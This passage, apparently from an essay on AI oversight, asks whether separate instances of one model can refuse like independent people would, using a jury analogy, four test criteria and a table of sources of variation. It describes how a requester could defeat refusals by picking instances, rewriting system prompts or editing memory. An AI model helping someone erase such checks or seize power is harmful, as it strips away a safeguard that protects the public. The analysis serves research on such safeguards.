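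The third jury consists of twelve copies of one person who follows the evidence carefully, but each copy has a different case file. One file contains a receipt showing that the accused was in another city. The copy with that file votes to acquit in every round and can show the receipt to the others, who may then change their votes. The jurors all have the same character, but the dissent is lasting and has a reason.

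Its weakness is that someone has to assemble the files. If the prosecutor assembles them and leaves out the receipt, all twelve copies will vote to convict. If twelve independent investigators assemble them, the prosecutor can't control what the copies know. Even then, a flaw in the original person's judgment, such as trusting every police witness, will affect all twelve votes. Deployed instances of one model are most like this third jury, and fresh instances given the same prompt are like the second.

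### Criteria for diversity

Four tests can show whether variation among instances could do the work that differences among people do.

The first is persistence. An instance that refuses a request should refuse again when someone repeats or rewords it, even after doing other work in between. A tester needs to return to the same instance, with its memory intact, because sampling a fresh one measures only the model's average behaviour.

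The instances must also differ from one another. If the tester asks each one several times, the ratio $D$ gives the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between instances. The tester should calculate it for the requests that matter, since instances that differ in their taste in poetry may all respond the same way to an order to falsify election results.

Third, the differences should respond to reasons. If an instance refuses because of a fact in its context, removing that fact should change its decision more often than removing an irrelevant one, and adding it to another instance's context should make that instance more likely to refuse too. Lasting differences can fail this test, as the notes about kindness and criticism did.

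The last test is whether the instances are independent of the requester, who should not be able to choose the instance, write its system prompt, edit its memory or replace it after a refusal. A tester could give a requester those powers one at a time and measure how many refusals remain.

| Source of the differences | Persistent | Different between instances | Responsive to reasons | Independent of the requester |
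|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from one prompt | Only if someone saves the context | No | No | Only if the requester can't ask again |
| Personas that the operator assigns | Yes, while the prompt stays | Yes, but perhaps not in refusals | Not necessarily | Not if the operator is the requester |
| Memory of work for the requester | Yes | Yes | Often not | No |
| Memory of work for other people | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Yes, if the requester can't edit it |
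| Models from separate developers | Yes | Yes, though their errors overlap | Varies | Yes, if the requester controls none of them |

Instances that work for other people and keep their own memories are the most promising way for a single model to meet all four criteria, and the least studied. Alisch and colleagues measured personality and social behaviour, and Liang and colleagues measured caution, fairness in judging work and cheating. Neither group tested whether long-running instances with separate histories would make different decisions about helping someone seize power.
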